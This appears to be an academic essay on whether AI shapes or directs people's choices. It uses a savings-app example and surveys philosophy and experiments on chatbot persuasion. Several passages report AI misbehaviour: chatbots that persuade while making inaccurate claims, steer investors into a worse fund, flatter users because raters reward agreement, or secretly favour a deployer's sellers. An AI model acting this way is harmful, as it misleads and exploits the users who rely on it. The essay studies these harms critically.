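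The savings app can do the same to a saver who checks Fund A, finds it suitable and stops there. Her reasoning about what she has seen may be faultless, but the provider made sure she saw its most profitable fund first. An assistant could get the same result by describing Fund A before the others. Parmer's objection therefore depends on whose ends the influence serves, and it applies to advice as well as to lists.

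### Domination and who controls the choice architect

A saver may like the fund her employer chose for her and still dislike the employer's power to choose it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, whose theory Schmidt uses, holds that a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in her choices and she doesn't control that power, even if they never use it. Schmidt calls such power *alien control*. Easy opt-outs and good results don't address this worry, because it concerns the relationship between the two parties rather than the outcome.

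Pettit holds that interference is harmless when the person subject to it controls it. Someone who wants to eat less sugar can give his partner the key to the sweet cupboard, on condition that he can have it back at 24 hours' notice. His partner then restricts his choices without dominating him. Schmidt argues that a government can similarly nudge its citizens without dominating them, provided the nudging is transparent and under democratic control.

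He asks the government to publish what kinds of nudge it uses and why, so that a watchful person could spot a particular instance with reasonable effort and work out its purpose. He doesn't require everyone to notice every nudge, because then one absent-minded diner would be enough to make a cafeteria's nudge unacceptable. He thinks most nudges can pass this test more easily than many ordinary laws. Few shoppers know how European farm subsidies affect the vegetables on sale, and a change from opt-in to opt-out is simple by comparison. That is a fair reply to critics who single out nudges, though it may only show that farm policy is too obscure.

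Schmidt's account of democratic control includes elections, but also courts, regulators and campaign groups that have the expertise to question officials and demand reasons from them. Citizens must always be able to contest a nudge and have it changed, much as the man with the sweet tooth can ask for his key, but they don't have to consent to each nudge in advance.

Schmidt says private companies typically meet neither condition. They seldom publish their marketing methods, and they answer to shareholders more than to the people they influence. His examples include gyms that lock optimistic customers into long contracts and internet firms that set lax privacy defaults.

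AI makes transparency harder for such companies. If the savings provider discloses that it ranks funds by the fee it earns, a watchful saver can work out from the list why Fund A comes first, but if it says only that it "personalises your experience", she can infer almost nothing about why she sees that order. The provider cannot tell her the actual reason if nobody there can explain the software's choice.

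A company might say that customers have control because they can leave if they are dissatisfied. Sunstein observed in his 2013 lectures that competition often punishes firms that exploit people's mistakes but can also reward them, in which case a firm that refuses to exploit its customers loses business to those that do. He gave mobile phone contracts, credit cards and mortgages as examples. A saver whose employer chose the app also can't easily leave. Schmidt's suggestion that people could choose which default applies to them is more promising. An app that let savers rank the funds by cost, and kept that setting until they changed it, would give them back some of the control that Schmidt's argument requires.

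Schmidt concludes that people who fear domination should want more public nudging. Governments can replace a company's nudge, as plain-packaging laws do for cigarettes, or regulate it, for instance by requiring stricter privacy defaults. They can also add a competing nudge, such as a traffic-light label on sugary food. Sometimes the threat of regulation may be enough. A regulator could likewise require any fund the savings app preselects to have low fees.

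But the charge of domination also applies to AI that gives advice. A company whose assistant advises millions of savers has power over them that they don't control, even if they can read every word the assistant writes. Schmidt's conditions seem just as necessary in that case.

### Choice engines and liberal AI

Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, argues for personalised nudges, which the inevitability of shaping doesn't justify by itself. He starts from evidence that giving everyone the same nudge can fail to help the people it is meant for. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people without it. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. People automatically enrolled in a plan that doesn't suit them may stay in it out of inertia. A policy can therefore move average behaviour in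 the right direction and still make people worse off overall. Sunstein thinks AI could direct help to those who would benefit and leave everyone else alone.

Sunstein calls the tool for this a *choice engine*. It takes information about a person and her preferences and returns one or more recommendations. Someone who wants a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours might get a short list. An engine for car buyers could counter *present bias*, the tendency to give too little weight to the future. In one study he cites, buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs like only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. He acknowledges that buyers in other research paid close attention to fuel economy, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

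Choice engines span both modes. The laptop engine gives advice. A retirement engine that enrols each worker in the plan most likely to improve her well-being sets a personalised default. Sunstein also describes a moderately paternalistic engine, which displays "are you sure you want to?" and requires several clicks before it allows a high-fee plan, and a highly paternalistic one, which may forbid every plan except the one it selects. That last restriction is a command, or something very like one, so the claim that AI steers people while preserving their freedom holds only for the gentler versions.

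Sunstein acknowledges that an engine may be crude or biased, and that its designers may put their own interests first. He calls a retirement engine "fiendish" if it helps the plan's provider instead of the workers, a description that fits the savings app. When he asked ChatGPT in 2024 for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it produced ten tactics, including inflated comparison prices and claims of scarcity, with ethical cautions at the beginning and end. He wants legal safeguards, which might include restrictions on hidden fees and on options that are plainly worse than the alternatives. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) warn that unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable, since the personalisation that helps people can also exploit what they don't know.

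In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein connects choice engines to the liberalism of John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly because people know things about their own lives that officials don't. He argues that an engine can respect this freedom while giving people information they lack and correcting their biases. He also says illiberal AI is already "in place", so he is describing what the technology could do, not how companies generally use it.

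The Cosmos Institute's reply essay, *Brave New Nudge*, objects to choice engines even when they work as intended. Mill also believed that people develop judgment only by using it, as they do muscles. Someone who follows an engine's advice on every car, investment and medical treatment for ten years still has all her options, but she may no longer be able to tell when to reject the advice. Her right to opt out would then give her little protection, and an engine that stopped serving her interests could easily exploit her.

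The essay also discusses who decides what counts as a bias. To steer a saver towards what she would choose if she were informed and unbiased, an engine needs a model of that better-informed saver. The essay argues that this model is the engine's construction, not an independent fact about her, and that the engine also changes her. After years of taking its recommendations, she may want what it recommends, and her satisfaction will seem to prove that the model was right.

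The essay's evidence on lost skills is suggestive, but it comes from a different kind of task. It cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and then 17% lower on an exam without it. A version of the chatbot designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. Homework is also meant to build skill, whereas few savers want to become good at picking funds. The worry is more serious for choices that help people work out what they care about, such as a change of career. It also seems to be a stronger objection to advice than to shaping, because an engine that names the best option leaves less of the thinking to the person than a list she has to compare herself.

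*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that designers stop building choice architectures and instead build systems that help people seek the truth for themselves. Such a savings assistant might ask the saver when she plans to retire and how she would cope with a large loss, and only then discuss the funds. It would still have to decide which questions to ask and in what order, so some choice architecture would remain. But the saver could see the questions and tell the assistant if it had left out one she cared about.

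## The case that open advice and commands are the greater danger

People who fear directing more than shaping worry that a saver who can see every question an assistant asks may still do whatever it tells her at the end. They accept that an instruction is easier to notice than the order of a list, but noticing an influence protects a person only if she resists it. She may not want to resist an adviser that argues well and seems to know more than she does.

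On this view, a strong open influence can do more harm than a weak hidden one. Suppose listing an expensive fund first moves 2 savers in 100 into it, while the assistant's recommendation moves 30. The recommendation is the bigger problem, even though all 30 savers know what the assistant recommended. Comparing open and hidden influences of equal strength is the right way to isolate the effect of visibility, but it leaves out differences in strength like this one.

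### Directives that replace a person's judgment

Joseph Raz's theory of authority explains how a directive can affect someone's reasoning more deeply than a default does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), Raz holds that an authoritative directive gives a person a *pre-emptive* reason. This combines a reason to do as the authority says, simply because the authority has said it, with an *exclusionary* reason not to act on her own view of the case for and against. The exclusion has limits. A manager who assigns a task can expect an employee to set aside the thought that another task would be more efficient, but the employee's worry that the task is dangerous may still count.

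If an employer orders a saver into Fund A, and she accepts the employer's authority over the scheme, she is no longer supposed to act on Fund C's lower fee. When the app preselects Fund A instead, that fee matters as much as it did before, and she can weigh it if she looks, though she may never look. If Levy is right that people take defaults as recommendations, some savers will defer to a default too, but nobody has asked them to stop weighing the options.

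In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how subjecting your will to someone else's could ever be justified. His answer is the *normal justification thesis*, which says that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by judging those reasons yourself. He adds that the directives should be based on your reasons. An assistant built to sell Fund A fails this requirement because the provider's fee income is not one of the saver's reasons for choosing a fund.

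Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A saver might be wise to copy a neighbour who is a brilliant investor, but his skill doesn't give him the right to order her to buy anything. Similarly, a brilliant AI's record may be a good reason to believe what it says, as with a doctor's diagnosis, but it doesn't seem to give the AI any right to issue orders.

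Belief is the more realistic concern with assistants. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes AI Preemptionism, the view that a user should let the output of a recognised AI authority replace her own reasons within its field. The argument for it is that if a system reliably outperforms you, you will be right more often by adopting its answer than by mixing in your own. This is persuasive where the system's track record covers the question. But an assistant's good record on pension rules is weak evidence of which fund it will recommend after the provider changes its instructions, and the saver can't see when that happens.

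Much everyday use of AI involves no such surrender. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who has an AI tool summarise articles she has already selected and must check the summary against the originals. The paper connects deference with hard problems, where people rely on whatever seems more capable than they are, and argues that seeing AI as humanlike makes deference easier. One rough test is whether the person's own reasons could still change the outcome. Suppose the saver notices Fund A's higher fee but buys the fund anyway because she assumes the assistant took the fee into account. The advice has then replaced her judgment in roughly Raz's sense, although nobody gave her an order.

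### How far AI can move opinions

Advice can influence people through argument as well as through deference. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, where 19 language models argued with UK adults about 707 political issues. Their three experiments produced 76,977 responses, some from people who took part more than once. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

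People who talked with GPT-4o changed their opinions by about 9 points more than a control group did, while those who read a 200-word message from it changed theirs by 6.1 points. Over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training and instructions could matter more. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points in persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal data about the user, the focus of much public worry, added less than half a point.

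The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points. An open model with 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, became at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to contain persuasive AI by supervising a few large companies.

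The models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% of the time under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of settings moved opinions by 15.9 points and made 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% of claims in an average conversation. The false claims look more like a by-product of packing so many claims into a conversation than the cause of the persuasion, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

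People also argue with one another, so it matters whether AI does it better. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations, but the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

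The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

The AI's advantage also held for a small decision about real money. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, asked participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so these results don't show how people respond to an AI that identifies itself. However, the paper cites earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

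In the attitude experiments, an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Participants were poor at spotting the false ones, since the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. They had not handed over their judgment in Raz's sense, because they were listening to reasons. But someone who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check most of them and has to take them on trust, which in practice is close to deference.

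Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered seven models. In the first, a video advertisement raised support for in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status by 13.5 percentage points, while four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3.

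The chatbots also shifted opinion against a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points. The researchers took the comparison figure for advertisements, 5.9 points, from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples, because a technical fault had replaced their own advertisement with a blank page. The advertisements lasted no more than a minute, whereas the chatbots typically wrote over 600 words, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in time spent.

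Chen and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that facts explain the effect. They reused the 2025 instruction to concentrate on information and found that it did not increase the effect overall. It increased the effect for the Claude models and Grok 4 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 points to 11.0. It now seems well established that chatbots can shift political opinions, but the reason may differ from model to model.

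### A chatbot that recommends the worse fund

A change in someone's political opinion isn't obviously a harm, because there may be no correct answer to compare it with. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built a choice in which one option is always better, and it closely resembles the savings app. Participants decided how many of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%. An investor who puts in *x* units each time ends up with

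A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91 × *G*

B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97 × *G*

where *G* is the growth of the index over the six periods. Since *G* is the same for both, the market can't affect which provider is better. A wins if *x* is 66 or less, and B wins if it is 67 or more. Someone who invests all 100 units gets 89.2*G* from A and 91.2*G* from B.

Some investors chose alone. Others first consulted a chatbot or a human adviser that the researchers had randomly assigned to promote the better provider or the worse one. The table gives the percentage of investors who picked the better provider.

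| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better provider | Adviser promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training required | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-reported financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose correctly. So the same chatbot could prevent many mistakes or cause even more, depending on an instruction that investors never saw. It had more influence than the lay advisers in both directions. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors received their advice.

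Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. This disclosure made no detectable difference, but it was weak because it left out the size of the bonus and which provider triggered it. Investors had reason to be suspicious but couldn't tell which way to correct. A saver would learn much more from a note that the provider earns more from Fund A, and Greubel and colleagues didn't test anything like that. Their neutral chatbot is an example of a slanted answer, and their bank chatbot is only partly an open recommendation.

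The results for capable investors are more worrying. Among people for whom B was the better provider, 87.7% chose it without help, but fewer than half did when either chatbot promoted A. Users also didn't seem to notice bad advice. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction with the neutral chatbot was 4.08 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A company that relied on complaints might therefore take a long time to discover a fault like this.

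### Orders from machines

All these experiments tested advice or argument. The AI never gave an order, and nobody faced a penalty for ignoring it, so the experiments offer no direct evidence on whether people obey machines. The claim that commands from AI are especially dangerous has much weaker support than the claim about persuasion, and relies heavily on the philosophy of authority.

In a direct test, a person and a program would give the same mistaken order, with the same penalty for refusing, and researchers would count how many people carried it out. They would also have to find out why people complied. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that to obey someone is to do what he says "because he tells you to do it". A courier who follows a bad route only because he fears losing work has not obeyed in that sense, since he has decided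 for himself that the risk of refusing is too great.

A protected complaints line would help when a courier follows a bad route out of fear, because he knows the route is bad and would probably say so if he could complain safely. A courier who assumes the software is right would see nothing to complain about, so somebody else would have to discover the mistake.

### Whether open influence can be answered

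Defenders of open influence reply that people can challenge it, for instance by pasting a recommendation into a rival assistant. Greubel and colleagues propose that firms check advice more systematically, by screening their systems' recommendations for products that are worse in every circumstance than an equivalent alternative, and by keeping records of those recommendations. Firms can do this because a recommendation names a product.

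Political arguments are harder to answer. The coached debaters could not keep up with the AI even though they had studied its methods, and an opponent may never learn what a chatbot has said in a private conversation. If opponents used AI themselves, Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper, the companies that build the best models would gain leverage, since they could decide which positions those models will argue for. They also see a more hopeful possibility, that persuasion through information leaves people better informed. That depends on the information being true, and accuracy varied widely between the models they tested.

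Defenders can also point out that people must choose to talk to an assistant. Everyone who opens the savings app sees its list, but only those who consult the assistant hear its case for Fund A. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) thought it unclear whether people would keep up demanding political discussions with an AI outside a paid survey. Participants in the later experiments on attitudes were also paid, and their conversations had a median length of 14 minutes. The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months. A campaign would need to reach people often, and many of them would not want to have the conversation.

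This reply works better for politics than for money. Few people seek out a chatbot to change their views on immigration, but many want help with a purchase. In a 2026 survey that Greubel and colleagues cite, 54% of 836 UK retail investors said they had used AI to find information about investments. A long conversation also seems unnecessary. The experiment required investors with an adviser to send at least one message, and the most common number was one. A single question just before a decision may be enough, and a saver who doesn't look at the fund again for years may have no later chance to reconsider.

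Asking for advice also doesn't mean agreeing to a sales pitch. A saver who asks which fund suits her has consented to an answer, and she may reasonably expect it to serve her interests. A courier who gets his work instructions from an app has even less choice, since he can't refuse to receive them and keep his job.

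## The case that the mode is not the moral question

A fourth view holds that shaping and directing are wrong for the same reasons, when they are wrong at all, and that switching from one to the other changes only the provider's method. A saver who asks for advice and gets a sales pitch has much the same complaint as one who finds an expensive fund preselected, because in both cases the provider put its fee ahead of her retirement. Supporters of this view disagree about what makes such influence wrong. Some point to the influencer's indifference to the person's own reasons, others to whose interests the influence serves, and others to whether anyone is accountable for it.

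### Manipulation in plain view

Much of the case against shaping relies on a link between manipulation and secrecy. The philosopher Michael Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless*, argues that secrecy is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. He borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous, so he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice feels guilty and cancels, though she may understand exactly what he is doing.

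In a second example, Zaire works in marketing and is an expert on targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more online advertisements for baby products. She knows why they are appearing and tries to ignore them, but she starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, so they would have to call these cases something else, just as they say the martini lover's friends only tempt her. Klenk uses a very similar case, from Moti Gorin, to support the opposite conclusion. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and makes no secret of his motive. She relapses and loses the promotion. Whether this is manipulation or temptation is debatable, but the rival has clearly wronged her without hiding anything.

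Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence definition makes manipulation depend on the victim. Under that definition, a salesman who appeals to a car buyer's pride hasn't manipulated her if she sees through it, even though he behaved as he would have with a more gullible customer. Klenk worries that this encourages governments to train the public to spot tricks instead of regulating the people who use them. Susser and colleagues can fairly reply to part of this that a failed attempt to manipulate someone can still be wrong, as attempted theft is. The examples of open manipulation are harder for them to answer.

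A patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating him. People also constantly rely on mental shortcuts they are unaware of, and Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that influence through these shortcuts is often legitimate.

### Careless influence

Klenk's alternative is that manipulation is careless influence. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively if and only if

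(a) they use some method to get a person to do, think or feel something, and

(b) they don't care whether that method shows the person any reasons she may have to do, think or feel it.

The second condition concerns the method. A salesman may know that a customer badly needs a car, but if he appeals to her pride simply because that sells cars, he is careless in Klenk's sense. Even good arguments can be manipulative. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk discusses a politician who offers voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. She would appeal to fear instead if it worked better. A campaign that told its chatbot to concentrate on facts because facts had changed the most minds in tests would also be acting manipulatively, even if every fact were true.

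Klenk now prefers the word "indifference", because "careless" made people think of laziness, and manipulators often plan with great care.

His standard example is an engagement-driven feed, such as YouTube's "watch next" feature, which serves to keep people watching. It may offer a viewer an extremist video or an excellent lecture, but it selects both for their likely effect on her attention, regardless of any reasons she has to watch them. Telling her how the feature works wouldn't change how it selects videos.

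Nobody at the company has to intend the result, because Klenk lets a feature's function take the place of an intention. So on his account, the fee table that software learned to move away from anxious savers is manipulative, though it is a hard case for the hidden-influence account. To detect such cases, Klenk suggests comparing what a system showed someone with what it would have shown her if the aim had been to reveal reasons to her. He presents this as a first idea, and it would be hard to carry out, since somebody would have to decide what the system would have shown with that aim.

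A flattering chatbot influences people openly, through statements they can read. Suppose a user describes her plan to leave her job and open a café, and the chatbot calls the plan brilliant. Developers train these models partly on human ratings, and *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) explains that raters reward agreement, so the models learn to agree. The chatbot praised the plan because praise earns good ratings. On Klenk's account, this is as manipulative as the feed, even if the café would have succeeded. The verdict might differ if raters had checked the model's arguments and rewarded the sound ones, but a user can't see how the developer trained the model.

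On this account, most selling is manipulative, and so are parents who coax small children and officials who choose a nudge because it works. Klenk accepts this because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral term and suspects that manipulation is often permissible. He is more concerned that all generative AI might turn out to be manipulative, because the term would then no longer distinguish its legitimate uses from its illegitimate ones. The account's breadth is a real drawback, because if one word covers both a parent who gets a toddler into a coat and a provider who steers savers into Fund A, something else has to explain why only the provider has done wrong.

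### Whose interests the influence serves

The obvious difference is that the parent acts for the child's sake. The law develops this idea in the concept of a *fiduciary*, someone such as a trustee who has undertaken to act in another person's interest and on whom that person reasonably relies. Lange argues that developers of AI assistants become fiduciaries when they design a system that presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it over months. They then owe her a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests ahead of hers.

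A developer can breach this duty of loyalty without harming anyone. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she personally profits from is in breach even if the venture does well, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision free of that conflict. Lange applies this reasoning to the measures developers use to improve their assistants. Measures that track real benefit to users create no conflict. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect guide to users' interests, and relying on them becomes a matter of loyalty if a developer knows they mislead but doesn't fix them because that would reduce engagement. Engagement measures tied to revenue create a conflict from the start.

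Lange proposes eliminating the conflict, neutralising it so that it can't affect decisions, or else stopping the activity. Neutralising it is harder for AI than for a human financial adviser. The adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas a developer may have trained a commercial assistant partly to increase engagement.

Other writers judge an AI's loyalty without regard to the mode. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent secretly instructed to prefer certain sellers, which limits the options it offers even when a lower price is available. Such an agent is working partly for the company that deployed it, whether it leaves the cheaper option off a list or argues against it. OpenAI's 2025 rules for its models, quoted in Finke and Casper's *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), likewise forbid an assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own "either directly or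 indirectly". The rules list selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as examples.

Advertising has made the conflict more immediate. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), by May 2026 ChatGPT could show some users labelled advertisements below its responses. The paper found no public documentation of an open auction for sponsored content within the responses. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that an assistant with a conflict of interest should at least disclose it, and otherwise remove it or decline to help.

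The interests test has two weaknesses. First, influence usually serves both sides, since a feed that shows people things they like also sells advertising, so the test has to focus on cases where the interests diverge and on whose interests take priority. Second, influence can serve a person well and still seem disrespectful. David Enoch's *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* describes someone who always raises the subject of holidays after dinner because he knows his partner gives way more easily after a good meal. Even if she would enjoy his choice more than her own, a relationship conducted this way does not fully respect her autonomy.

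Enoch thinks that even a transparent, well-meant savings default leaves the saver without full autonomy. He divides autonomy into having the final say over one's life and living by one's deepest commitments. A saver who wants a secure retirement and stays in a good default has both, since she could have opted out and the outcome suits her. But her having the final say isn't why the outcome suits her, and Enoch holds that full autonomy requires the right connection between the two. He leaves open when breaking that connection is wrong. On his view, shaping choices has a drawback that good advice lacks. But he also counts blindly following an authority as a failure of autonomy, and some users follow AI assistants that way.

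### Whether anyone has to answer for it

A provider might put every saver in a suitable fund, yet nobody could stop it if it later chose unsuitable ones. Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, consider this unaccountable power the central problem. They examine AI that analyses people's data to target them with attempts to change their behaviour, as feeds, search engines and online advertising do. Like Klenk, they think manipulation can be completely open, because many human weaknesses persist even when people know about them.

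Benn and Lazar argue that the wrong to each individual is often small, since a targeted advertisement seldom changes anyone's decision and usually concerns a minor purchase. But small chances add up across a population, an effect they call *stochastic manipulation*. If a message changes the vote of one person in 200, no voter can show that it changed hers, but in an electorate of 10 million it changes 50,000 votes. A few companies hold this power, and their only claim to legitimacy is that users consented, which Benn and Lazar think counts for little. Schmidt makes a similar argument about domination, but he is more hopeful about governments. Benn and Lazar think giving governments the same access to people's digital lives would be even worse.

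Their low estimate of individual effects dates from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. It may not hold for AI advice, because a chatbot in an experiment by Greubel and colleagues talked many investors into the worse fund. An investor who follows such advice has a serious complaint of her own.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) distinguishes resisting a system from contesting it. A saver who learns to scroll past the first fund is resisting, and the provider can ignore her. If she demands to know why the funds are listed in that order and demands a refund of the extra fees, she is contesting the system, and she needs an identifiable person or institution that has to respond. Under the accountability test, influence is acceptable only where people can make such demands and get an answer.

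### The savings app under each test

Suppose the provider wants savers in Fund A because of the fee. It can make Fund A the default, or have the app's voice assistant recommend the fund and mention only its good points.

| Test | Fund A as the default | Fund A as spoken advice |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Fails: the provider relies on inertia and would have ticked whichever fund paid it most. | Fails: the provider wants the assistant to give whatever reasons sell the fund. |
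| Interests | Fails: the fee determined the default. | Fails: the fee determined the recommendation. |
| Accountability | Fails if nobody has to explain the default or compensate the saver. | Fails if nobody has to explain the advice or compensate the saver. |

The verdicts match in every row. Lange limits his argument to assistants that people use over long periods, so applying the interests test to the default extends it. The extension seems reasonable because a saver relies on the provider's judgment in both cases.

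The agreement is less complete if the provider sincerely wants each saver in a cheap fund that suits her. Both versions then pass the interests test. The advice also passes Klenk's test if it explains the fund's costs and risks because those matter to her. The default probably fails it, because the provider is counting on her to do nothing. A note beside the box would give her reasons, but the default would also work on savers who never read the note. If Levy is right that people take defaults as recommendations, the default might pass. Otherwise Klenk would have to call it manipulative but permissible, which is a difference between the modes even if it doesn't make the default wrong.

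Accountability may favour either mode. When every member starts in the same default fund, anyone can check the rule. Spoken advice is harder to check without a recording, because the saver has only her memory of it and the assistant may recommend something else when she asks again. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that chatbots can name different products when people repeat a request. But if the app sets a different default for each saver and keeps transcripts of every conversation, the advice is easier to challenge than the default.

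### The mode as a warning sign

Someone who accepts all this can still want stricter rules for shaping, because one of two equally bad wrongs may be much harder to detect. Suppose a provider can gain £1 million by steering savers into Fund A, and regulators discover slanted advice in one case in four but a slanted default in only one in twenty. A fine deters the provider only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. The fine would therefore have to exceed £4 million for slanted advice and £20 million for a slanted default. Regulators could instead raise the chance of discovery by requiring providers to keep records of their defaults.

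Klenk concedes that nobody can directly observe the aims and purposes by which he defines manipulation, which gives this argument some support. A regulator has to work from outward signs, and can easily establish whether a company preselected a fund or recommended it. Supporters of the fourth view can therefore accept different rules for the two without changing their minds about what makes influence wrong.

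Those who hold that the mode is not the moral question can still doubt that it is a reliable sign of wrongdoing. Lange points out that each reply from a flattering assistant can look helpful by itself, and that the gradual harm may be visible only in data the developer holds. In that case, a wrong is as hard to detect in open statements as in a ranking. It might be more useful to know whether the company earns more from one option, whether it treats each user differently, and whether anyone keeps a record. Rules based on those features would also cover an assistant that selects the options and gives advice about them in the same reply.

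### What the four views disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about values and would survive any amount of evidence. Much of the rest comes down to five questions of fact:

1. *Strength.* Does advice move people further than a ranking or a default does under similar conditions? The case against open direction depends heavily on a yes.
2. *Visibility.* How often do people notice each kind of influence, and do they work out whom it benefits? If they miss slanted advice as often as slanted rankings, the case against shaping loses much of its force.
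3. *Lasting effects.* Do feeds and defaults change people's habits and preferences over months and years, while the effects of a conversation fade? A weak influence that lasts could matter more than a strong one that doesn't.
4. *Consent.* Do people understand what they are agreeing to, and can they leave without much trouble? The claim that shaping leaves people freer assumes that they can opt out in practice.
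5. *Oversight.* Can outsiders find out what a system showed or told each person, and get it corrected? If they can do this far more easily for one mode than for the other, even people who think the mode is morally irrelevant have a reason to regulate the two differently.

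## Which mode moves people more, and which they notice

People may fail to notice an influence because it is too weak to affect them, so researchers have to measure strength and visibility together. Three research teams did this in 2026, using a bookshop, a general-purpose chatbot and a writing tool.

### A ranked list against a persuasive chatbot

The bookshop experiments by Salvi and colleagues come closest to comparing the two modes directly. In January and February 2026, 2,012 regular e-book readers browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and picked one to receive afterwards. On the search page, which listed ten books at a time, the software moved two randomly chosen "sponsored" books to the top. In the four chat versions, each search by the assistant brought up five books, one of them sponsored. A random fifth of the books on display were sponsored, so if promotion had no effect, people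 would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, whatever their tastes.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Reported any bias | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | 11.7% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 10.7% | −3.2 points |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 22.3% | −5.2 points |
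| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | 39.9% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 14.6% | −5.2 points |

Search placement had no detectable effect, since 22.4% is too close to the 20% expected by chance to rule out luck. Chat placement beat chance but wasn't clearly stronger than search placement. When the researchers told the assistant to persuade, about 41 in 100 people chose a sponsored book when they would otherwise have chosen something else. The result was similar for all five models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

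Chat persuasion, which used a slanted answer, outperformed chat placement by 34 points. The comparison is fair in one respect, because neither version disclosed the sponsorship.

But putting a book first is a mild way to shape a choice. Shoppers could still see the alternatives beside it, and they had already said what kind of book they wanted. A real shop could push rival books off the first page or put its preferred book in the basket by default. Automatic enrolment in US pension plans raised participation by 37 percentage points, close to the persuasive assistant's effect. So the experiment supports the claim that persuasion is stronger than position in a list, but it doesn't show that directing is stronger than shaping in general.

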